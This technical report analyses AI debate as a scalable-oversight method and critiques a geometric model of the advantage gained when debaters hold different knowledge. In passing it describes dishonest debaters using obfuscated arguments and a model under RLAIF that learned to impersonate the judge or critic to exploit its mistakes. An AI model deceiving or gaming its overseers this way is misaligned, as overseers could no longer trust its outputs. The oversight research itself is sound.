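# Debate among several AI debaters: what theory says about the best achievable outcome

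## How AI debate works and what its best outcome means

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor could not check alone. AI debaters argue over an answer before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner or gives the answer a numerical score for how good it is by the judge's standard. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to keep supervising AI systems once their work is too long or difficult for people to check line by line. Most of the theory concerns two debaters who know the same things. When several debaters each know something different, it is less obvious what the best possible result is, or whether it depends on who speaks first and how the judge combines their contributions.

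### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. Developers would use the game to train models, and a trained model can then answer questions without debating.

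"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead at first. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible arguments and replies, but if both debaters chose their strongest move at each turn, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

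All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. If it holds, they expect debaters to be honest at equilibrium, where no debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. They also require that debaters be unable to fake the information they reveal, which matters a good deal once debaters hold private facts. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

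### What perfect play can decide

The best-known result about debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system gives it a proposed solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can answer questions in a harder class called NP. Adding an opponent who can attack the solution lets the judge answer still harder questions, as does each further turn. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation took exponentially long. More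 precisely, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if her two counts add up to 26, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice has to split that half in the same way, and after at most seven halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each step and then test whether that last number is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about thirty halvings.

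These arguments may not fully apply to real systems, and Irving and colleagues call them only analogies. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist even if no training process can find it. They construct cases in which competing debaters can never learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

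The 2018 work also includes a small experiment that uses digit recognition as a stand-in for hard questions. Both debaters see an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge does not. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels. Given six pixels chosen at random, the judge identifies 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the debaters choose the six pixels, and the liar has to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater wins 88.9% of the time. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", though the debaters know more only than the judge, not than each other.

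Speaking order already matters in this game. The honest debater wins 87.4% of the time when it moves first and 90.4% when it moves second. Irving and colleagues regard such an advantage as a nuisance to measure and remove. They suggest having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, running two debates with the order reversed, or adding a points bonus like the one the second player receives in Go.

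Irving and colleagues briefly consider a variant with more than two debaters. A new pair speaks at each step and the judge decides who won each pair, so a debater at step seven has no reason to defend a false statement that another debater made at step two. But the judge has to assess statements in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than judging the whole, and equilibria are harder to compute with many players than in a two-player zero-sum game. They think the variant could be stronger than two-player debate if those difficulties were solved. However, it adds debaters without giving them different knowledge, and elsewhere in the proposal they recommend using the same network weights for both sides and even letting each debater read the other's internal activations. They also discuss a problem closer to this report's question, which is that many judgments need several lines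 of evidence at once, while a debate follows only one. They suggest that a debater could state a summary of all the evidence and let its opponent attack any part of it. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

### The later proofs

In the 2018 result, an honest debater may need unlimited computing power to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes that requirement for a narrower class of problems. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. In the paper's example of a long legal contract, a person would read a fixed number of sentences regardless of the contract's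 length. The debater must, however, write out its entire argument in a form that people could check.

Debates can avoid writing out a whole argument by breaking a claim into subclaims, and those into smaller ones. Such debates are open to a trick called an obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know there is one. In prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, one debater proposes the subclaims and the other only puts a probability on each. The first debater must then say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, so it loses if it has hidden the flaw even from itself. The current version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that an honest estimator needs computing power comparable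 to its opponent's. A correct argument is sure to win only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities would not overturn its conclusion. This version also corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random and catch her with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she had said 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could change the answer, and Bob might have to read all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that a claim is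 this fragile. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question and not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can need substantially fewer queries.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

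These strong results concern computing power and the judge's effort, but they leave open what happens when the debaters know different things. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, list among debate's assumptions that the two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. These assumptions exclude the case of several truthful debaters, none of whom has the whole answer. Lechner and colleagues argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. If they are right, differences in knowledge among debaters deserve at least as much theoretical study as differences in computing power.

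### Three specialists and one patient

Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, all equally likely. Three specialists each hold one test result, and each result rules out a different disease. The head of the ward is the judge and has to name the disease. The score is the probability that the judge names the right one.

An aggregation rule turns separate contributions into one result, and here the choice of rule decides nearly everything:

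- Picking one: the head of the ward follows a single specialist, who still has three diseases to choose from. The score is 1/3.
- Voting: each specialist guesses among the three diseases left to them, and the most common guess wins, with a random draw in case of a tie. Of the 27 equally likely sets of guesses, one has all three specialists right and six have exactly two right. In nine more the true disease is in a three-way tie, which it wins a third of the time. The score is (1 + 6 + 3)/27, or about 0.37.
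- Combining: the head of the ward lays the three results side by side. Three diseases drop out, one remains, and the score is 1.

Each specialist knows the same things in all three cases. Voting does so badly because a guess reveals very little about the test result it is based on. Votes taken after an exchange of answers are a separate case with their own results.

In this example, the best single debater scores 1/3. The pooled score, the best possible if the debaters could combine everything they know, is 1. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) calls the difference between these two scores the debate advantage and derives a formula for it in a geometric model of what each debater knows. Here the debate advantage is 2/3.

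Young's benchmark for the single debater is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model judges a system's outputs against written principles and those judgments replace human ratings as the training reward. In Young's model, debate between two systems with identical knowledge has no advantage over RLAIF, because the systems have no different knowledge to combine.

Experiment suggests that differences in knowledge between the debaters cannot be the whole value of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model to play both sides on mathematics problems before a weaker judge. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% with plain RLAIF. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer during training, whereas under RLAIF the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The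 gain in accuracy is small, and the debates needed word limits, without which the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. Still, the two sides shared all their weights, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the gain. Young assumes a judge who evaluates perfectly and so makes no mistakes for a model to exploit.

The score that debaters actually reach in equilibrium can lie well below the pooled score. Suppose that, in the ward example, a prize for naming the right disease is split equally among the specialists who get it right. Each specialist may announce their test result before everyone writes down a name. If all three stay silent, each can expect 0.235 of the prize. A specialist who alone announces a result still has a 1/3 chance of being right, but raises each colleague's chance to 1/2, so their own expected share drops to 0.194. Whatever the others do, a specialist expects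 a larger share by staying silent, because an announcement helps only their competitors. All three therefore stay silent in equilibrium, and the head of the ward, who hears three names and no results, can do no better than a score of 0.37. If all three had announced their results, the score would have been 1, and each specialist would have received a third of the prize, which is more than they can expect from silence.

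Young defines the debate advantage by assuming that equilibrium play reaches the pooled score, but later in the same paper he constructs a game whose equilibrium falls short of it. He therefore describes the advantage as an upper bound on what debate can add. The actual gain may be far smaller. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that in one zero-sum model the judge is exactly as likely to err as without debate, because the debaters' incentive is to persuade and their messages therefore carry no information. Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the hope that Irving and colleagues place in honest equilibria probably comes from whether the judge can check what the debaters reveal. A judge who can check it has a reason to listen, but may have none if the debaters make only unsupported claims.

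## Two debaters with different knowledge: the geometric model

Young derives his formula for the debate advantage from a model in which each debater's knowledge is a set of directions in space, and the judge's standard is one more direction. The formula is correct and follows from Pythagoras's theorem. But it applies only if someone can merge what the two debaters know into a single output, and it doesn't support Young's claim that the advantage grows without bound as their knowledge becomes less alike.

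### Knowledge as directions in space

A language model turns any text into a long list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Young represents every possible output as such an arrow. Each debater can produce only the outputs whose arrows lie in its own subspace, which may be a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. He calls debater A's subspace V_A and debater B's V_B, and for simplicity gives both the same number of dimensions.

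The judge's standard is the preference direction w, an arrow of length 1. An output's score is the inner product of its arrow with w, which measures how far the output extends in w's direction. Young states no limit on an output's length, but his formulas need one, because otherwise a debater could raise its score by lengthening its arrow. If every output has length 1, A's best output is the one in V_A that points closest to w's direction. Its score, K_A, is the length of w's projection onto V_A, which is like the shadow w would cast if light fell perpendicular to the subspace. K_A is 1 if V_A contains w and 0 if V_A is perpendicular to w. Young treats K_A as the best score that RLAIF could reach with A alone.

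For example, suppose a question involves medicine and law, represented by perpendicular directions. The judge's standard w is 0.8 of the medical direction plus 0.6 of the legal one, which has length 1 because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Debater A knows only medicine and scores 0.8, while debater B knows only law and scores 0.6. An output that combines medicine and law in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6 points along w and scores 1, so the debate advantage is 0.2.

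A companion paper, *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026), also treats values as directions. It supposes that training on internet text encodes human values as directions inside a model, and that the written principles used in RLAIF, often called a constitution, select some of those directions. How well the model encodes values then limits what RLAIF can achieve. The paper also allows that a constitution could select antisocial directions. A similar caution applies to debate, since w is only the judge's standard, and an output that scores 1 against a bad standard is also bad.

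Two subspaces usually neither coincide nor stand at right angles, and describing how they differ can take several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between an arrow in V_A and an arrow in V_B. Each later one is the smallest angle between arrows perpendicular to those already chosen, until no dimensions remain. Risteski and Trenčevski (2001), in *Principal Values and Principal Subspaces of Two Subspaces of Vector Spaces*, give an example in four dimensions. One plane contains the first and second axes. The other contains the first axis tilted towards the third by an angle φ, and the second axis tilted towards the fourth by the same angle, so both principal angles are φ. If only the second axis were tilted, the planes would share the first axis, and the angles would be 0 and φ.

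### Deriving the formula

In each of these closest pairs, u lies in V_A, v lies in V_B, and the angle between them is θ. B's arrow v splits into two parts. One has length cos θ and lies along u, so A can already represent it. The other has length sin θ and is perpendicular to everything in V_A. Its direction is what B adds, and Young calls it a private direction. Every pair with an angle above zero supplies one private direction, and these directions are all perpendicular to each other.

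The private information value η measures how much of w lies along these private directions. If w has component p along u and q along v, its component along the private direction is

(q − p cos θ) / sin θ.

Squaring these components, adding them and taking the square root gives η. The division by sin θ causes problems when θ is very small.

Everything in the combined space is now either in V_A or along a private direction, and the two parts are perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the pooled score is K_A² + η². Subtracting the better single score gives the debate advantage:

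Δ = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A

Here A must be the better debater. In the example of medicine and law, K_A is 0.8 and η is 0.6, so the formula gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, as before. If we used the legal debater's score as K_A instead, we would get 0.4, the gain over the worse debater.

Young also gives upper and lower limits on the advantage, Δ. The hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is at most as long as the other two sides together, so the pooled score is at most K_A + η, and Δ is at most η. The formula can be rewritten as Δ = η² / (pooled score + K_A), so the same limit on the pooled score means that Δ is at least η² / (2K_A + η).

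Suppose the better debater scores 0.6 alone. If the private information value η is 0.2, the pooled score is √0.40, or about 0.632. The advantage is then about 0.03, very close to the lower of its two limits, 0.029 and 0.2. If η is 0.6, the pooled score is √0.72, or about 0.849, and the advantage is about 0.25, between limits of 0.2 and 0.6. Tripling η makes the advantage nearly eight times as large because a short step at right angles to a long arrow hardly changes the distance from the origin.

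Young distinguishes two regimes. When η is much smaller than K_A, the advantage is roughly η²/(2K_A), which he thinks is unlikely to justify running a debate. When η is much larger than K_A, the advantage is roughly η, and he calls debate essential. The advantage rises smoothly with η from one regime to the other, although Young describes the change as a phase transition. Where η equals K_A, the advantage is about 0.41 times K_A.

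He also states that Δ equals its upper limit, η, when K_A is zero. This is true but trivial. A is the better debater, so if A scores zero, B does too, and w is perpendicular to both subspaces and to every combination of them. Then η is also zero, and there is nothing to gain.

### When the debaters know the same things

If V_A and V_B are the same subspace, all the principal angles are zero and there are no private directions. The pooled score then equals K_A and Δ is zero, so debate has no advantage over RLAIF. Young suggests viewing RLAIF as a single-round debate in which a model judges its own output against the principles.

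Different knowledge is necessary for an advantage but doesn't guarantee one. Two debaters may differ in almost everything they know and still have Δ = 0 if the differences are irrelevant to the judge's standard. For example, if the question is purely medical and both know the medicine, it doesn't matter that one also knows law and the other music.

Young calls this result same-corpus equivalence, where a corpus is the text used to train a model. But the proof assumes identical subspaces, which is a stronger condition than a shared corpus. He acknowledges elsewhere that randomness between training runs is enough to produce angles above zero. Two models trained on the same corpus would therefore usually have slightly different subspaces, and in the geometric model a slight difference can have a very large effect.

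The result also depends on a perfect judge. Young mentions that real judges make mistakes, but he considers this irrelevant when the debaters share their knowledge, since both methods would converge to the same result anyway. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which one model played both sides, is evidence against this. Training the model with a checker that knew the right answers brought its peak accuracy to 77.3%, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between plain RLAIF and that level.

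Kenton and colleagues suspect that accuracy rose because the judge stayed reliable for longer, though they haven't established the mechanism. Under plain RLAIF, the model learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in its comments, and did so in about 90% of its outputs by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic present, the judge kept checking the solutions step by step, and the critic often pointed out steps that the other side had skipped. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first debater reply to the critic made up for much of the damage.

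Random mistakes might well be as harmless as Young expects, because they average out over many judgments. Systematic mistakes don't.

Young sees a second benefit of debate when the standard is ambiguous, by which he means that several outputs tie for the best score. When the debaters have the same knowledge, both debate and RLAIF choose among the tied outputs according to how likely the model already was to produce each one. He suggests that debaters with different knowledge might break the tie better. That seems plausible, but Δ can't measure the improvement, because all the tied outputs have the same score. To call one of them better, we would need a standard other than w.

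### Picking a winner or combining the contributions

The formula depends on an assumption about what a debate can produce. Young writes that at equilibrium debate can access "any output representable in either model's subspace". Taken literally, this means only the outputs that A or B could produce alone. His calculation uses a much larger set, the sum of the two subspaces, which contains every arrow you can make by adding one from V_A to one from V_B. In the medicine and law example, the literal reading allows only purely medical and purely legal answers, while the sum also includes every mixture.

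This choice determines whether there is any advantage. If the judge reads both contributions and adopts one of them, the best available score is the higher of K_A and K_B. The advantage Δ is measured against that same score, so it is zero for every pair of subspaces and every preference direction. Any advantage therefore comes from combining the contributions, and a judge who only declares a winner, as in the 2018 game, can't obtain it.

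In Young's Proposition 16, debater A can represent features 1 and 2, and debater B can represent features 3 and 4. An output's score is the smaller of its amounts of feature 1 and feature 3. A can't supply feature 3 and B can't supply feature 1, so each scores zero alone, and a judge who can only pick one of their outputs also gets zero. In the two-round protocol, A first proposes an output with as much of feature 1 as possible, and B then adds feature 3 to it. If outputs have length 1, the best combination points halfway between the two features and scores about 0.71.

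Young's theorem doesn't cover this construction, his most striking example of what debate could add, for two reasons. First, B's output in the second round contains feature 1, which lies outside its subspace. The protocol works only because B can build on what it has just read, which the basic model doesn't allow. Second, the construction doesn't use a linear score. With a linear score, two debaters who each score zero always have a pooled score of zero, because an arrow perpendicular to both subspaces is perpendicular to their sum.

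Later in the paper, Young lets subspaces grow. In each round, B reveals the private direction most relevant to the judge's standard, and A adds it to its own subspace. He proves that A reaches the pooled score in at most as many rounds as there are private directions, but one round is enough. For example, if w has components of 0.3 and 0.4 along two private directions, B can reveal the direction that mixes them in the ratio 3 to 4, which captures the full 0.5. However, his definition requires the revealed direction to lie in B's subspace and be perpendicular to everything in A's. Such a direction exists only if at least one principal angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the process can't start for most pairs of debaters.

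Picking a winner can still be useful when Δ is zero. Suppose A and B both know the medicine, but only B knows the law, and A's other knowledge is irrelevant. A scores 0.8 and B scores 1. The pooled score is also 1, so Δ is zero, but a judge who mistakenly followed A would lose 0.2. Young classifies such one-sided knowledge as a case with a positive advantage, but the advantage is always zero, because a debater who has all the relevant knowledge can reach the pooled score alone. The example in his proof isn't one-sided, since each debater holds half of what matters and scores 0.71 alone. The best output in that example also lies outside A's subspace, although according to the proposition A reveals it.

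Δ measures the gain over the better debater, as if someone already knew which debater was better. Finding this out is a large part of a judge's job, and Irving and colleagues designed debate to help with it. A judge may therefore benefit substantially from a debate even when Δ is zero.

Evidence from related work is mixed on whether AI systems can combine contributions in practice. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) compares picking the best of a model's several attempts at a question with writing a new answer based on all of them. Unlike a picked attempt, a new answer can be correct even when every attempt was wrong. The new answers differed from the majority vote on 5–7% of questions, and on average they were more helpful where they differed. On HealthBench, a set of health questions without simple right answers, they beat the next best method by a statistically significant margin.

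However, *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier findings that supposedly combined answers often copy one of the inputs. It reports that picking one answer can work as well as combining them and is easier to train, because developers can check every candidate answer in advance. Both papers concern answers to one question rather than pieces of knowledge split between debaters, so they show only that combining is sometimes possible. When a supposed combination is a copy, the score is that of a single debater and includes none of Δ.

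### How large the advantage can be

Young summarises his results with a special case in which all the principal angles equal θ and the judge's standard has the same component along each of the paired directions. Then η = K_A tan(θ/2). He concludes that the advantage is negligible for similar debaters and "grows without bound" as the angles approach 90 degrees.

The second half of that conclusion is false. Principal angles are at most 90 degrees, so θ/2 is at most 45 degrees and its tangent is at most 1. In this special case, therefore, η never exceeds K_A, and the advantage never exceeds (√2 − 1)K_A, or about 0.41K_A. More generally, the advantage is bounded because w has length 1 and no output scores more than 1. At 90 degrees, Young's large-angle approximation, Δ ≈ η, would give an advantage of about K_A, more than twice the true value.

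The limit of 0.41 holds for any two debaters whose subspaces are perpendicular, whatever the judge's standard. The pooled score is then √(K_A² + K_B²), which can't exceed √2 times K_A because B is no better than A. The ward example from earlier does not fit this limit. Two specialists who have each ruled out a different disease raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of half. Probabilities and lengths of projections aren't quite comparable, but a linear score with perpendicular subspaces evidently misses some of the ways that separate pieces of knowledge support each other.

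The linear model allows η to be much larger than K_A only when at least one of the angles is small. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) gives the extreme values of the average of two projections. This result implies that the average of K_A² and K_B² is at least sin²(θ/2) times the square of the pooled score, where θ is now the smallest principal angle above zero. Because A is the better debater, K_A² is at least as large as that average, so the pooled score is at most K_A / sin(θ/2) and η is at most K_A cot(θ/2). For η to be five times K_A, for instance, at least one angle must be above zero but below about 23 degrees.

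The table compares Young's special case with the largest advantage that any preference direction could produce at the same angle. Both columns give Δ as a multiple of K_A.

| Angle θ | Young's special case | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.004 | 10.5 |
| 30° | 0.035 | 2.9 |
| 60° | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 90° | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The largest possible advantage, relative to what the better debater could do alone, falls as the debaters' knowledge becomes less alike. Young describes the opposite trend because his special case assumes that w has equal components along u and v. If the components are equal in size but opposite in sign, the same calculation gives cot(θ/2) instead of tan(θ/2).

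For example, suppose the two debaters' lines are 10 degrees apart. If the judge's standard, w, lies midway between them, each debater scores 0.996 alone and the pooled score is 1, so combining adds only 0.004. If w lies in the same plane but at right angles to that midline, each debater scores 0.087 alone and the pooled score is still 1, so combining adds 0.91. Only the judge's standard differs between the two cases, so the angles between two debaters don't determine how much a debate between them would gain, even within this model.

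### Debaters who are almost identical

An advantage of 0.91 is suspiciously large for two debaters who know nearly the same thing. Suppose V_A is a line along the first axis, V_B is a line tilted 10 degrees from it towards the second axis, and w points along the second axis. A scores 0 and B scores 0.17, but the pooled score is 1. If the tilt is 1 degree, B's score drops to about 0.02, but the pooled score is still 1. With no tilt, the lines coincide and the pooled score is 0.

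So the pooled score drops abruptly from 1 to 0 when the two subspaces become identical, which is where Young expects debate and RLAIF to agree. The two-debater formula has no other abrupt change. It gives no advantage when the subspaces are identical, but it doesn't guarantee that the advantage is small when they are nearly identical.

The jump comes from dividing by sin θ. When the two lines are 10 degrees apart, producing an output along the second axis requires taking 5.76 times B's direction and subtracting 5.67 times A's. The two terms nearly cancel, leaving the small difference between the debaters, greatly magnified. At 1 degree both multipliers are about 57, and at a tenth of a degree about 573. This causes no difficulty in exact arithmetic, but with real models, any error in a debater's contribution would be magnified along with the difference.

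A simple correction is to add noise. Suppose each debater's contribution carries an independent random error, typically one tenth as long as the contribution. Suppose also that the combined output, including the errors, must have a typical length of 1, so that large errors use up length that could have gone towards w. The best combination then scores 0.78 instead of 1 at 10 degrees, 0.12 at 1 degree, and about 0.01 at a tenth of a degree. The pooled score now falls smoothly to zero as the debaters become identical. Two debaters with perpendicular knowledge still score 0.995. A limit on how much anyone may magnify a contribution would have a similar effect.

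Young's model includes neither noise nor such a limit. Adding either one would make the model support something closer to his original intuition, because very similar debaters would gain little from combining what they know. But the size of the gain would then depend on the amount of error and on whether the two debaters make the same errors, and the principal angles don't determine either. As *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out, two random errors can have the same dominant direction, so that the angle between them is zero, and still be statistically independent.

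### The limitations Young acknowledges

Young discusses several weaknesses of the model in the preprint's first version, dated 5 March 2026. He accepts that a linear score is a simplification, because a constitution may require outputs to be helpful, harmless and honest all at once, and may treat harmfulness as all-or-nothing. A single direction w also can't describe a standard that several quite different outputs would satisfy equally well. He suggests using several preference directions instead, but leaves this to future work.

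He defends the linear score on the grounds that any smooth score is roughly linear close to a particular output. This is reasonable for small improvements, but it is least convincing where he considers debate essential, because the pooled output is then far from anything one debater could produce. He also maintains that his main insight, that the advantage depends on the angles between the subspaces and the preference structure, would hold without linearity. In a broad sense it probably would, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of score. For two debaters with perpendicular knowledge, a linear score limits the gain to 41% of the better debater's score, while the score in Proposition 16 lets them go from zero to 0.71.

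He expects an imperfect judge to cause different problems depending on what each debater knows. If only one debater knows the better output, the judge may fail to recognise it. If the best output needs knowledge from both, the debaters may put it together and the judge may still not see that it is better. He suggests that a fuller analysis would treat the judge's quality as a variable alongside the difference in knowledge.

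The model also assumes that both debaters' outputs have arrows in the same space. Models with different architectures represent text differently, so researchers would first have to translate one representation into the other. Methods for this exist, but they introduce errors, and Young concedes that the resulting angles may reflect the translation as much as the models. He considers the assumption most natural for models fine-tuned from a common base, meaning copies of one model that developers trained further on different specialised material. He expects the angles between such models to be close to zero for general knowledge and possibly large for their specialities. But the formula is least reliable at small angles. An error of 1 degree hardly matters when the measured angle is 80 degrees, but whether an angle is 1 degree or 0 can decide whether the pooled score is 1 or 0.

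## More than two debaters: order, credit and diminishing returns

Young's formula for two debaters also works for larger groups, because a group that has already pooled its knowledge can be treated as a single debater when the next one joins. He correctly concludes that the pooled score is the same whatever order the debaters join in. He also claims that each new debater adds no more than the one before, provided the most useful debaters join first. That claim is false, and a developer who relies on it to decide when to stop adding debaters can lose much of what the group could achieve.

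### Adding debaters one at a time

Suppose there are n debaters with subspaces V₁ to Vₙ. Let Sⱼ be the sum of the first j subspaces, and let Pⱼ be the squared length of w's projection onto Sⱼ. Pⱼ is the squared pooled score of the first j debaters. P₀ is zero because an empty group can't represent anything.

When debater j joins, the squared pooled score rises by

ηⱼ² = Pⱼ − Pⱼ₋₁

Here ηⱼ is the private information value from the two-debater model, with the earlier debaters in the role of A and the newcomer in the role of B. Adding up the rises gives

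η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₙ² = (P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁) = Pₙ

P₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do P₂ through Pₙ₋₁. Only Pₙ remains, since P₀ is zero. This telescoping sum is the whole proof of Young's Proposition 11. No term is negative, because w's projection can't get shorter when the space grows. The terms add up to at most 1, because w has length 1.

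The total is the same in every order because Sₙ is the same space whoever joins first. The same cancellation works for any score, geometric or not, that depends only on who is in the group. In the ward example, the head of the ward has a 1/4 chance of naming the disease with no test results, 1/3 with one, 1/2 with two and 1 with all three. The rises of 1/12, 1/6 and 1/2 add up to 3/4 in every order. Order is irrelevant here because we assume that everything each debater knows reaches the judge. If debaters pass on only their conclusions, order can change the result.

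Suppose three debaters know medicine, law and finance, represented by perpendicular directions, and w = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The squares of these components are about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. If the debaters join in that order, the pooled score rises from 0 to about 0.60, 0.85 and then 1, so the gains are about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Medicine and law each add 0.36 to the squared score, but law raises the score by less because it joins later.

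If finance joins first, followed by medicine and law, the gains are 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. The total is still 1, but the finance debater's gain has risen from 0.15 to 0.53, although it knows the same things. A developer who paid each debater for the rise in score when it joined would be paying partly for its position in the order.

### Gains that rise

In Proposition 12, Young claims that the gain in score never rises from one step to the next under what he calls the greedy ordering, in which the debater with the largest ηⱼ joins at each step. He derives a stopping rule from this in Corollary 13, which is to add no more debaters once the next gain would be less than c, the cost of each debater. He approximates that gain by η² divided by twice the current score, so the rule is to stop once the current score reaches η²/(2c).

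The rule works in the simple case. At a cost of 0.2 per debater, law is worth adding because it gains 0.25, but finance isn't because it gains only 0.15. The approximate formula gives the same answer, since 0.28/0.4 is 0.7 and the score has already reached 0.85. The approximation always slightly overstates the gain, so on its own it could lead a developer to add a debater that wasn't worth the cost, but not to leave out one that was.

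The following example breaks the rule. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let w = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₃. Each debater knows a single direction:

- A knows e₁.
- B knows cos 10°·e₂ + sin 10°·e₃, which is mostly e₂.
- C knows e₂, which is irrelevant to the judge's standard.

Alone, A scores 0.6, B scores 0.14 and C scores 0, so A joins first under the greedy rule. B would then add 0.016 and C would add nothing, so B joins next. With B present, C adds 0.384 and brings the score to 1.

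If each debater costs 0.05, a developer following the rule would add A, find that no other single debater would raise the score by more than 0.016, and stop at a score of 0.6. Adding both B and C would cost another 0.10 but raise the score by 0.40.

A newcomer's gain is √(K² + η²) − K, where K is the group's current score. Young correctly shows that this gain falls as K rises if η stays fixed, which establishes part (ii) of the proposition, where every debater is assumed to bring the same η. The mistake in the proof is to overlook that a debater's η can change as others join. C's η is 0 when only A is present and 0.79 once B has joined. The greedy ordering guarantees that nobody available now has a larger η than the debater chosen, but it doesn't limit how large someone else's η may become afterwards.

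The counterexample doesn't depend on B and C being only 10 degrees apart. That suspicion is reasonable, because the two-debater model gives implausibly large advantages at small angles. If B and C are 30 degrees apart, the gains are 0.60, 0.12 and 0.28, and the last gain exceeds the second at any angle below about 41 degrees. With the random errors from the previous section added, the gains at 10 degrees are still about 0.60, 0.016 and 0.25.

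### Information that is worth more together

B and C hold complementary information, which means their two pieces are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a judge wants to know the weight of a truck's cargo, B knows the truck's loaded weight, and C knows its empty weight. If trucks vary in weight far more than cargoes do, the judge can learn little about the cargo from B's figure alone and nothing from C's alone, but can subtract C's figure from B's to get the exact answer.

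*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines pieces of information as complements if each becomes more valuable to a decision maker who learns the others, and as substitutes if each becomes less valuable. Its example of complements is temperature and dew point for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Each is only loosely related to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, because each is probably worth less to someone who already has the other.

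The test results in the ward example are also complements, since each adds more than the last (1/12, then 1/6, then 1/2). At a cost of 0.1 each, the stopping rule would have the head of the ward consult nobody, because the first result adds only 0.083, even though consulting all three would add 0.75 for a cost of 0.3. The nonlinear score in Young's Proposition 16 behaves similarly, because only the second debater's contribution raises it. Proposition 12 doesn't cover that score, but the comparison suggests that its conclusion wouldn't hold for a more realistic score.

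Statisticians have long known the same problem in regression, which predicts a target from a weighted sum of variables. The usual measure of success, R², is the share of the target's variation that the prediction explains. If each debater knows one direction, the squared pooled score equals the R² from predicting w with the debaters' directions. A suppressor variable is a predictor that makes another one more informative when both are in the model. C is a suppressor for B because it cancels the irrelevant part of what B knows.

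*Submodularity in Statistics* (Johnson, Stine and Foster, 2015) repeats a small example from a textbook by Miller. The target takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and it is exactly the difference between two predictors whose values are all close to 1,000 or −1,000. Their correlations with the target are 0 and −0.0016, so each looks useless on its own. A third predictor has a correlation of 0.45, so greedy selection takes it first. Neither of the other two then seems worth adding, although together they predict the target perfectly.

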